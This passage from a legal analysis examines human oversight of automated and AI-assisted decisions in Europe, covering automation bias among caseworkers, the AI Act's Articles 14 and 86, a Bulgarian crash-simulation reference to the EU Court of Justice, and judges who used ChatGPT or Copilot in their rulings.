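The override rate is the same in the first and third rows, even though the clerks may have done a perfect job in the first and missed at least 1,900 mistakes in the third. The rate may also exclude some disagreement, since a clerk who expects a wrong profile could change an answer before the software calculates the profile.

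The clerks' working conditions are more informative. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the software recorded every change and that clerks were supposed to type in a justification. They did not have to justify accepting a profile. A clerk might therefore leave a profile unchanged even if she was sure it was wrong.

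Such a clerk does not trust the computer too much, so this is not quite automation bias, though the effect on the unemployed person is the same. Training clerks to be more sceptical would not help much, so the job centre would have to give them more time and stop penalising disagreement. American judges do not need a supervisor's approval to ignore a score, which may partly explain why they do so more often than the clerks do.

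### Lawyers and caseworkers with language models

The risk scores in these studies mostly use old statistical methods, and the Polish system has not been used for years. Newer experiments test language models, which can read a file and explain a recommendation in ordinary language.

The most relevant experiment concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. If a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. Staff receive up to 30,000 such requests a year and have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without any AI, and found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out a default judgment, such as a debt that was too old.

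The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It states whether each requirement is met and quotes the supporting passage from the file. After training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took about a quarter less time. They noticed 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor asked for more than it had claimed in the original complaint, while students without the assistant noticed 11. Students with the assistant noticed the most serious defects in nine of 11 cases and those without it in eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

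The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some mistakes that students working alone avoided, but the assistant's correct answers helped them more than these mistakes hurt them.

This is good evidence that a human check can work, at least for a task like this one. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the debtor's last payment date, the student can check the quoted page for that date, which is much faster than searching 55 pages. A benefits official cannot check a fraud score of 87 this way, because no page in the file shows whether it is right. Law students in a four-hour study may also be more alert than staff who have reviewed thousands of files. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, but staff who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for them.

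Other experiments suggest that the form of the advice matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose the correct legal provision when reporting illegal content online. Some received "evaluative" assistance, which presents evidence for and against different answers, while others received a more conventional explanation of the AI's choice. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than those with the conventional explanation. An authority could therefore probably improve its officials' checks by changing how it presents the AI's advice.

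Advice can also make people decide when they should admit uncertainty. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 Americans could consult an AI on six questions or decline to answer. They were ordinary online participants, but the finding matters for benefits offices, where the best response to a doubtful flag is often to admit uncertainty and ask the claimant.

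There is less evidence on caseworkers themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. That result does not show how well caseworkers do when the chatbot is wrong, which matters more to a court.

### Overseers who do not notice discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission report an experiment that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, one programmed to be fair and the other to discriminate. Some participants later took part in interviews and workshops.

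Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from the fair or the unfair system. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the unfair system. With the fair system, decisions were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

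The 55% rate shows that these professionals were exercising independent judgment, but their judgment did not filter out the unfair recommendations. A court that looked only at overrides would probably miss that failure. The professionals would have had difficulty spotting unfair recommendations, because discrimination often becomes visible only across many cases. A lender who reads one woman's application may find a plausible reason to reject it and never learn that the system accepts men with the same income.

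As in the English case on facial recognition, someone has to test the system as a whole and also the final decisions, because officials may add their own bias.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU legislation to deal with automation bias by name. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Under Article 26, the public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For benefits systems, these duties apply from December 2027.

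Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily help an official catch more errors. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers argue that the Act should require tests of human oversight.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that officials must catch, or oblige anyone to record how often they override the system or how long they spend on each file. A manufacturer could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a button for rejecting the result. The authority could train its staff and give them the power to use the button. Both might then formally comply even if the officials approve nearly every false flag. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that just adding a person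 is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, and that authorities should not use that person to deflect responsibility.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers may exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. But two people comparing the same similar faces will tend to make the same mistake, so both could confirm close to one in five. The second check is much more useful if the person doing it does not know what the first person decided.

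### Evidence a court could ask for

A court that wants to know whether officials' checks work could start by comparing how often officials override the system with how often it is wrong. To find the error rate, experienced staff would decide a random sample of files again without seeing the system's results. Suppose the system was wrong in 12% of cases, while officials normally override it in 2%. Even if every override was correct, officials caught only one error in six. The sample should include people the system did not flag, or it will miss those it should have flagged.

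Test cases with known answers give a more direct measure. Airport security services already project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits office could add 80 invented files to its officials' normal work, 40 with false fraud flags and 40 with correct ones, without stopping any real person's payment. The correct flags are necessary because an official who rejected every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

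If officials approve 30 of the 40 false flags, the check is clearly poor, but the files may have been difficult. To find out, the office can give the same files to other officials with the flags hidden. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a similarly designed study, in which clinicians decided three cases alone and then six with AI input. The researchers showed one group some predictions they knew to be inaccurate and hid these from the other group. Hiding them reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, so an authority that changes its system to counter automation bias needs to test the new version too.

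Time records are easier to collect, and most case-management software probably produces them already, but a court needs something to compare them with. In Los Angeles, the researchers' assistants took an average of 14 minutes to apply the full guidelines to a case, whereas court staff had about four minutes for 55 pages, or a little over four seconds a page. That gap would justify asking which requirements the staff had skipped. But a court should not assume that a faster check is always a worse one, because the students with the AI assistant were both faster and more accurate.

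An authority could also have officials write down a provisional decision and their reasons before they see the output. The record would show how often officials already agreed with the system and how often it changed their minds. Officials would also find it harder to accept a score first and invent reasons later. This takes extra time, so an office might do it only for a random sample of files. It will not work if officials see only files the system has flagged, because they will know that each one is considered suspicious. The office would have to mix in some unflagged files.

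The other measures show how well officials check in general, but a claimant's own official may have been careless even if the office is usually careful. Any reasons he recorded before seeing the flag would be evidence about her own case. If the official wrote that the man at her address was a lodger, and changed his mind only after the flag appeared, the court could ask him what else in the file had persuaded him.

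## Accident-simulation software in a Bulgarian insurance trial

The person who checks a computer's result in a trial is often an expert witness whose work the judge usually cannot repeat. The Sofia District Court has asked the EU Court of Justice whether a judge may rely on such a check.

Two Bulgarian insurers, DZI – Obshto Zastrahovane and ZK Lev Ins, are in dispute before the Sofia court. The court's expert wrote his report using a program that simulates a road accident from data he enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The program's makers had not intended it for the EU market. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains. The Sofia court expects to base its judgment on his report.

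The Bulgarian court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, asking whether the AI Act covers an expert's software, whether the expert must verify the result manually, how much of the algorithm he must explain, and whether a court can invoke the Act before its provisions apply. The questions are published in the EU's Official Journal, and the Court of Justice had apparently not answered them by early December 2026.

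### What the expert can check

Programs of this kind calculate how vehicles moved before and after an impact. The expert typically enters what he knows, such as the cars' weights and where they came to rest, and adjusts the unknown values until the simulation fits the evidence. One simple calculation shows how much can depend on a single entry. If a car skids to a standstill, its speed at the start of the skid is roughly

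*v* = √(2*μgd*)

where *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *d* is the length of the skid. Suppose the skid marks are 20 metres long. With a friction value of 0.7, which is plausible for dry asphalt, the car was travelling at about 60 km/h. With 0.5, which might suit a wet road, it was travelling at about 50. If the speed limit was 50, the choice between these values could decide which insurer pays.

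In its questions, the Sofia court mentions several kinds of check, and each catches different errors. An expert who recalculates the speed by hand will notice if the program gives 90 km/h where the formula gives 60. But if he wrongly enters a friction coefficient of 0.7 for a wet road and uses it again in his own calculation, he will get the same wrong speed of 60 km/h both times.

The expert can also compare the result with his professional experience, but this is only a limited check, because after most accidents nobody finds out how fast the cars were going. An expert who has reconstructed 500 crashes may have been wrong by 10 km/h in many of them without knowing it. Crash tests at known speeds would show him how accurate the program is, like the German metrology institute's tests of speed cameras, but the Sofia court's questions do not mention such tests.

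The third check is to replace the program's default settings with values that fit the case. This matters for software from another market, whose defaults might be set for heavier cars or different roads. Changing the settings also gives the expert some freedom to steer the result, so he should record what he changed and why.

### Whether verification is enough

The third question is whether a court may use the report *only if* the expert has manually verified the result. The eighth is whether that verification alone satisfies the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice could easily answer yes to the third and no to the eighth. The check would then be required, but it would not replace explaining the result to the parties.

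Expert verification has advantages as a test for automatic reliance. The expert knows the field and works on one case at a time, and the parties can question him in court. A benefits official who approves dozens of flags a day offers none of these safeguards. But the expert is also defending his own report, and a judge who knows no physics may be unable to tell a thorough check from a quick one. If the expert's signature were enough, and he had simply trusted the program, the judge would be relying on output that nobody had tested.

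The Court could choose among several requirements:

| What the expert must provide | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A signed statement that he verified the result | Cheap, but the output may remain untested |
| A second calculation by a different method | Exposes large software errors, but not a wrong value that he used in both |
| All inputs, settings and the program version | The other side can run the simulation again with different values, if it can get the program |
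| A full account of the algorithm | An outside specialist can look for faults in the method, but many proprietary programs may become unusable in court |

The seventh question is whether the expert must account for every calculation and assumption, even elementary steps that provide no concrete information about the dispute. EU Law Radar thinks that a yes would effectively keep proprietary software out of court, because no vendor would disclose that much. It warns that if the answer is no, experts will explain only as much as the software licence permits. It expects the Court to settle on something in between.

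The risk to vendors would be smaller if they could disclose the algorithm confidentially to the judge or an independent specialist, as credit agencies may have to disclose their formulas. Full disclosure would also be a poor way to find many errors. For example, a friction value that was wrong for a wet road would appear in a list of inputs, but not in the complete source code.

The third row therefore seems the best minimum for a simulation, together with a statement of how much the result changes when the uncertain values change. A result of "between 50 and 60 km/h, depending on the road surface" is more useful to a judge than "60 km/h, verified". Both sides would still run the same version of the program, so this minimum would not expose a fault in it, and the second calculation remains valuable.

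### Does the AI Act cover an expert's tool?

Most of the Sofia court's questions rely on the AI Act, which may not apply to the program. A crash simulation may only solve equations of motion, and the Act is not meant to cover such rule-based software. The court says the program "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether the Act applies.

If the program counts as AI, the next issue is whether it is high-risk. Point 8 of Annex III lists systems intended for use by judicial authorities, or by others acting "on their behalf". The system must help the authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying that law to the case. An expert is not a judicial authority, so the classification also depends on whether he acts on the court's behalf.

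Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a court-appointed expert can act on the court's behalf, but only if the court gave him the task and he carries it out under its instructions and control. An expert appointed by one of the parties does not act on the court's behalf. If a court's expert and a party's expert ran the same program on the same crash, only the court's expert could therefore bring the program within point 8.

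The draft also says that a system need only assist with either working out what the facts and the law are or applying the law to those facts. It excludes tools that merely transcribe hearings, search documents or put events in order. A program that calculates a driver's speed goes further, because it draws a conclusion about what happened.

However, classification depends on the maker's intended purpose. A maker that sells its program to insurers for settling claims has not designed it for courts, even if an expert later uses it in one. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties, including technical documentation and risk management. An expert who adapted the program for use in court might therefore take on these duties, which few individual experts could fulfil.

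EU Law Radar argues for a broader reading. The Act's preamble justifies the high-risk category by the danger of bias, error and opacity, and that danger is the same whoever runs the software, because the output ends up in the same judgment. The argument is persuasive as policy but harder to reconcile with the words "on their behalf", which would mean little if every expert's tool qualified.

The Commission is clear that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, though an expert's manual check could help to meet the Act's requirements. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

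### What Article 86 would give the parties

Article 86 applies when a deployer (whoever uses the AI system) makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article's text.

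This is much less than a full account of the algorithm. In the insurers' case, it might mean explaining that the program calculated a speed of 60 km/h, that the expert chose the friction value, and that the judge found the driver at fault mainly because of that speed. The Sofia court also reads requirements for human oversight and traceability into Article 86, but the article's text mentions neither. Article 14 covers human oversight.

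Article 86 also fits the case badly because it is written for decisions made by the organisation that uses the system. Here the expert used the program, but the judge will decide. On a literal reading, the expert owes no explanation because he decided nothing, and the court owes none because it used no AI system. It is also unclear whether an insurance company can claim the right to an explanation, although companies have some fundamental rights, including the right to a fair trial.

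The second question is whether Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a court to rely on software from outside the EU market. This question has an even weaker legal basis, because Article 101 prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition and has no obvious connection with expert evidence.

### A mobile phone bill and a demand for the source code

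The same Sofia court had already referred a case about the AI Act to the EU Court of Justice in November 2024. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, he argued that the company's automatic calculation of the fees was automated decision-making under Article 86.

*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the 17 questions the court referred. The court asks whether judges can demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company, whether they can review the automated result, and whether an automated system needs to involve lawyers or senior court officials with "high moral and ethical standards". It also asks whether a customer may have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its calculation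 only after suing him.

Article 86 probably does not help this customer, since Annex III does not list telephone billing. The article also gives a right to the person affected and does not address a court's power to order disclosure. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but that requirement would apply only to systems the article covers.

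Consumer law looks more promising. In *Profi Credit Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a judge with serious doubts about a lender's claim could require the lender to produce the agreement on which the claim was based. A judge could use similar reasoning to make a phone company show how it arrived at a bill.

The judge would rarely need the source code. Part of the dispute is whether the company may base compensation for ending the contract early on the standard fee, even though the customer had agreed to a lower promotional fee. If the standard fee is €20 a month, the promotional fee is €12, and ten months remain, the company could claim €200 at the standard rate or €120 at the promotional rate. The judge can work out both figures from the contract and then decide which one the law allows, but she could not check an opaque crash simulation this way.

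*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) described both Bulgarian references as undecided in May. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Court of Justice gave a judgment on unfair terms in telecommunications contracts. That judgment may have been in the Yettel case. If so, the Court could have settled the contract questions without addressing AI.

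### Invoking the Act before it applies

Smith thought that neither reference could yet succeed under Article 86, which was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter were later postponed to December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them has been postponed.

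The Sofia court's last two questions are whether a court can seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. A yes would give national courts an early answer they could use in many later cases, but it could be unfair to an expert who wrote his report before he had to keep particular records.

If the answer is no, the Court of Justice may declare most of the reference inadmissible, since it does not give advisory opinions on hypothetical problems. A party who wanted an explanation could still reasonably argue that Article 86 concerns the decision, which in this case will be the judgment the Sofia court has yet to give.

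### Does the court draw strongly on the simulation?

EU Law Radar suggests applying by analogy the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, where the Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision because the bank drew strongly on it. The test would be whether the judge draws strongly on an output that neither she nor the expert generated. She clearly does if she adopts the simulated speed and nothing else in the file supports it, and the expert's signature hardly changes that.

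This reasoning would help with the gap in Article 86, which resembles the gap between the bank and the credit agency. The Court of Justice could treat the expert and the court as one for this purpose, so that the parties get an explanation.

In other respects, the comparison is weak. *SCHUFA* interpreted the GDPR, which protects individuals' personal data, whereas this dispute is between two companies. The credit agency's software calculated the score alone, but the Sofia expert entered the data and changed the settings. The rejected borrower also had nobody to question, while the insurers can question the expert and ask for a second report. A properly conducted trial already offers the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

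Judges also draw strongly on nearly all technical evidence, including blood tests and structural surveys, so the test would cover most expert reports regardless of their reliability.

### The right to comment before the expert finishes

Even if the AI Act does not apply, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights will. The leading Strasbourg case on expert reports is *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), which did not involve software. A young woman died after several operations at a hospital in Nancy, and her parents believed doctors had given her too much of the anaesthetic halothane. They sued in the administrative court, which appointed a medical expert.

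The expert interviewed hospital staff, including the surgeon and the anaesthetist, without telling the parents, and used documents the parents had not seen. He found no negligence, and the court dismissed their claim. The parents had received his report and could criticise it in court, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this did not give them a real chance to comment effectively.

The Strasbourg court gave two main reasons. The expert had to answer practically the same question as the domestic court, and the subject was outside the judges' knowledge. His report was therefore likely to have "a preponderant influence on the assessment of the facts", although the judges did not have to follow it. Nothing had prevented the expert from involving the parents earlier, when they could still have questioned the staff. The Strasbourg court required that parties be able to take a proper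 part in the proceedings, but it did not say that they may attend every interview or see every document.

The Court of Justice adopted this reasoning in *Steffensen* (2003), a German case about laboratory tests on food. It held that a national court may have to exclude technical evidence if the person concerned cannot comment on it effectively. The Court could therefore address the Sofia court's main concern without relying on the AI Act, if the insurers' dispute falls within the scope of EU law.

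For comment on a crash simulation to be effective, both insurers would have to see the planned inputs before the expert completes his report. If one of them produced a weather record showing that the road was wet, the expert could run the program again with a different friction value. A party who first sees the friction value at trial has to attack a finished report, which the expert may be reluctant to abandon.

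The parties can do this only if they know that the expert used such a program. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a British judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI. This was in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales.

*Mantovanelli* helps less when the method is opaque. The parents in that case would have known what to ask the anaesthetist, but an insurer that sees every input may still not know why the program calculated a particular speed from them. The insurer's expert would have to test the program, and software that nobody sells in the EU may be hard to obtain. If neither side's expert can test it, a judge could reasonably give the simulation little weight unless other evidence supports it.

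Because *Mantovanelli* was not a criminal case, its reasoning could also help the benefits claimant. Suppose a court appoints an expert who uses software to estimate from electricity readings how many people live in her flat. The program's estimate is two, and the expert confirms that such high consumption is typical of two people. If he had shown her the readings first, she could have told him that her electric heater accounted for the high consumption.

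## Judges who use generative AI

When an expert relies on software, the parties can comment on the expert's report, but they may never find out if the judge asks a language model a question while writing the judgment. A few European judges have openly said they used one. The European Court of Human Rights has apparently not yet ruled on the practice, but its older cases on fair trials suggest what the problems are.

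### ChatGPT and the neighbour's solar panels

In June 2024 a judge at the Gelderland district court in the Netherlands had to estimate the damage from lost sunlight. A man said his solar panels had become 77% less profitable because his neighbour had added a floor to his house. *Judge uses ChatGPT*, a commentary by the law firm FLIB, says the parties had not supplied enough information for an accurate figure, so the judge estimated one after the hearing, while writing the judgment.

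A Dutch judge relied partly on ChatGPT for the average lifespan of solar panels, the average price of electricity and the finding that damaged insulation could not be reused (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025, *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*). The judge used a lifespan of 27.5 years, the midpoint of the estimated 25 to 30 years (DutchReview, *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*).

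A few years' difference in the panels' lifespan can change how much their owner receives. Suppose the panels were ten years old and the extra floor cost him €200 a year. He would receive €3,500 if panels last 27.5 years, €3,000 if they last 25 and €4,000 if they last 30.

ChatGPT could not yet search the internet, so its answer did not come from a source that anyone could look up. The word "partly" suggests that the judge also relied on something else, but none of these accounts identifies it. The parties apparently learned from the judgment that the judge had used ChatGPT. DutchNews' *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024) reports that the court later said the chatbot's influence had been minor, but that experts doubted that using it had been responsible.

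### A tax judge who explained what he had done

Judge Christopher McNall was more careful in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a case in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber). About £15 million in tax was at stake, and the taxpayers wanted HMRC, the British tax authority, to search for more documents. McNall ordered new searches in four of the five categories they had asked for, but narrowed two of them. He then added a section that began, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

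McNall used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. The judiciary's guidance directed judges to a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps what they enter confidential. He thought the case suited AI because he was deciding it on paper, without witnesses, and nobody's honesty was in question.

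The decision does not mention any earlier notice to the parties, who could seek permission to appeal within 56 days. It contains good evidence that McNall thought for himself. He took a middle course between the two sides and noted that the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list.

His check may miss omissions. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the most important letter, and a judge will notice only if she also reads the original. Reading the original is manageable with five sets of written arguments, as in this case, but with 5,000 pages it would take most of the time the summary was meant to save.

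The taxpayers probably could not have complained to the European Court of Human Rights anyway. In *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001), the Court held that Article 6 of the Convention does not cover ordinary tax disputes, because they do not concern civil rights and obligations. Article 6 clearly covers the Dutch neighbours' dispute.

### When the precedents do not exist

By early December 2026, no higher court in Europe appeared to have set aside a judgment because of errors from a judge's use of AI, although unreported cases may exist. Courts elsewhere have dealt with such errors and disagree about the consequences.

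India's Supreme Court took the strictest view in July 2026, when it quashed a verdict based on precedents that AI had invented (Deccan Chronicle, *Supreme Court Quashes Verdict Based on AI-Generated Precedents*, 2026). Mittal's *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (2026) reports that the court considered such judgments void. In April, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because he relied on decisions that an AI tool had made up. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) adds that the parties had to choose a new arbitrator more than eight months after the award.

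An acting judge in Johannesburg ruled on a dispute between two parents over where their children should go to school, and at least 11 of his citations were fictitious or inaccurate. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that three judges still dismissed the appeal because his findings were correct. One of them said the errors were consistent with AI hallucinations and referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, but nobody had established that he used AI.

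An appeal court could disregard the invented cases and ask whether the remaining reasons support the result. But 11 false citations are grounds to doubt the rest of the judgment, and even whether the judge wrote it. The South African outcome is easier to defend because three appeal judges considered the dispute themselves, so the parents eventually received a proper decision. It would be much harder to defend if those judges had only said that the result seemed right.

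The closest European decision seems to involve a human expert. In January 2026 the Munich appeal court set aside a judgment and sent the case back, partly because the lower court had not critically assessed an expert's report and formed its own opinion (OLG München, 2026). The same objection would presumably apply to a judge who copied a chatbot's answer without assessing it.

### Facts the parties could not comment on

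The parties' right to comment, which France violated in *Mantovanelli*, also covers material that a court finds itself. In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had relied on documents it had gathered and not shown to the parties.

*YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a British disability benefits case in the Upper Tribunal (Administrative Appeals Chamber), concerned a lower tribunal that did its own research and got the wrong answer. It used that answer to assess the claimant's credibility and never let her comment on it. The official summary does not mention AI, but a judge who did research with a chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

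If the Dutch court had consulted the parties, the panels' owner might have submitted the manufacturer's data for his model, and the other neighbour might have shown that the panels were already wearing out. Judges need not consult the parties about facts that everyone knows, such as the short days in December. But the lifespan of a solar panel is hardly common knowledge, since ChatGPT's answer spanned five years.

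Some Dutch commentators compared the judge to one who googles a fact, and thought the method acceptable if the parties had been able to discuss the answer. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree. They argue that ChatGPT's output is not an original source that anyone can verify, and that it makes little sense to ask the parties about it, especially if they don't know which version the judge used or what the judge asked. They add that a chatbot's answer is not an original source even when it includes links.

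This is a good reason not to rely on the answer, but the parties could still have replied with their own evidence. If a newer model links to a manufacturer's data sheet, the judge can send the data sheet to the parties. Better still, she can ask them, instead of the chatbot, how long the panels last.

The Dutch judge has a reasonable defence. Dutch law allows judges to estimate damage they cannot calculate exactly, and another round of letters might have cost more than the difference was worth. But a short email giving both sides a week to comment on the figure of 27.5 years would have cost very little.

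### Reasons that only look individual

The registry of the European Court of Human Rights explains that the rule against automatic and stereotyped reasons, which Latvia's courts broke in the child-abduction case, came up again in *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2)* (2017). After the Court found a woman's criminal trial unfair, Portugal's Supreme Court refused to reopen her case because it thought the Court's judgment raised no serious doubts about her conviction. She objected to this interpretation, but the Grand Chamber found no violation, by nine votes to eight.

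The test works well for detecting stock paragraphs. If 300 judgments all state that "the court has considered the claimant's arguments and finds them unconvincing", a reader can see that the judge may not have considered any of the arguments. But a language model could write 300 different texts, each mentioning details such as the claimant's flat, her lodger and her bank statements, which would look much less stereotypical even if the judge had thought no harder about the cases.

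Having to give reasons also helps the judge because, as the registry explains, it obliges her to base her reasoning on objective arguments. A judge who cannot explain why she disbelieves the story about the lodger may realise that she should believe it. She is less likely to realise this if she decides first and then asks a model to justify the result, because the model will usually produce a plausible justification.

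### Who has to write the reasons

In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), one judge convicted and sentenced two defendants, and other judges, who had taken no part in the trial, wrote the reasons. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because these other judges had not seen the witnesses and could not know first-hand why the trial judge had believed them.

By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Iancu v. Romania* (2021). A judge had retired before she could sign a judgment, so the court's president signed it on her behalf. An assistant judge had drafted the reasons, as Romanian law allowed. The Strasbourg court found no violation partly because the judges who had examined the evidence had adopted the judgment, and the assistant judge had attended the hearings and deliberations.

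A judge therefore does not have to draft every sentence herself. If she dictates ten points explaining why she disbelieved a witness, and a model turns them into paragraphs that she corrects, the situation resembles *Iancu*. If she gives the model the file and the verdict and asks it to write the reasons, the situation is closer to the Slovenian case, because the model has no information about the hearing or what persuaded her.

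Defenders of AI drafting can point out that the Slovenian trial judge never adopted the reasons that others wrote, whereas a judge who signs an AI draft makes its reasons her own. That difference matters little unless she reads the draft critically and rewrites what she disagrees with.

AI summaries of testimony raise a related problem. In *Cutean v. Romania* (2014), the panel that convicted the defendant included none of the judges who had first heard him and the witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights held that transcripts could not make up for their absence. An AI summary contains less than a transcript, so it could not have done so either. McNall avoided this problem by using AI in a case without witnesses.

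### Could secret use make a judge look biased?

The European Court of Human Rights examines impartiality in two ways. Under the subjective test, it considers whether the judge was personally biased, and presumes that she was not until someone proves it. Under the objective test, it considers whether verifiable facts could raise legitimate doubts about her impartiality, even if she was fair. The party's fears matter, but they must be objectively justified. In *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982), the Court found a violation because the presiding judge had previously headed the section of the prosecutor's office that handled the case, although there was no sign that he was actually biased.

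If a claimant discovers that a judge secretly used a model to summarise her arguments, she may reasonably wonder who chose the model, what the judge asked it and whether the summary favoured the other side. But a general suspicion of AI is unlikely to satisfy the objective test. A model that misstates both parties' arguments is unreliable but not biased towards either.

The complaint would be stronger if the AI tool were connected to one side, for instance if a judge used Copilot in a dispute between Microsoft and a customer. A saved prompt could be even more damaging. If the judge had asked for "a judgment dismissing this claim" a week before the hearing, the claimant would have good evidence that the judge had already decided the case.

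A party can use this test only if she learns that the judge used AI, so a judge who doesn't disclose it is safer from challenge than one who does. Critics could object to the Dutch judge's use of ChatGPT only because the judgment mentioned it. A duty to disclose would remove the advantage of staying silent. Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law, wants courts to tell applicants whether and how AI was used in their case, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026).

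A duty to disclose the use of AI needs a limit, because disclosing that a judge used a spelling checker does not help anyone. It could cover any use that might affect the content of the decision, such as finding facts or precedents, summarising arguments or drafting reasons.

### The comparison with clerks, databases and templates

Judges have always had help with their work, and they rarely describe it. McNall noted that they are not generally obliged to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Many sign drafts written by clerks whom the parties never meet, so it may seem inconsistent to require more disclosure when the help comes from software.

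Comparing generative AI with a clerk is fair where the judge can easily check the work. If she asks for a two-page chronology of a 40-page file, it hardly matters whether a clerk or an AI wrote it. But a clerk can attend the hearing, explain why he left something out and be dismissed for inventing a precedent. A clerk who does not know how long solar panels last would normally look it up and give the judge the source.

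Different clerks also make different mistakes, so if one overlooks a tenancy agreement, a clerk at the appeal court may well find it. But if both courts use the same model to summarise the file, it may leave out the agreement both times, and the appeal will be a weaker safeguard.

A traditional database returns documents that exist, although it may rank the most useful one low. Some AI tools now come close to this by answering from a legal collection and showing their sources. Van Duin and Rietveld give the Dutch tool GenIA-L as an example, but warn that it can still combine information that does not belong together or rely on an article that a new law has made obsolete. Fikfak worries that the chatbot the Strasbourg Court plans to introduce for its case law might present a rule without the facts that explain it. A judge can avoid these problems by reading the cases, as she should when using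 a database.

Templates are predictable because someone has approved the wording and the judge knows it. They are useful for explaining a time limit but dangerous when a judge uses one to answer an individual argument. AI has nearly the opposite weakness, since a judge can use it to answer every argument individually without having considered any of them.

The comparison works for help the judge can check against the file. It does not justify taking unsourced facts from a model, or having the model invent reasons for a decision the judge has not thought through.

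### Italy's rule and the European guidance

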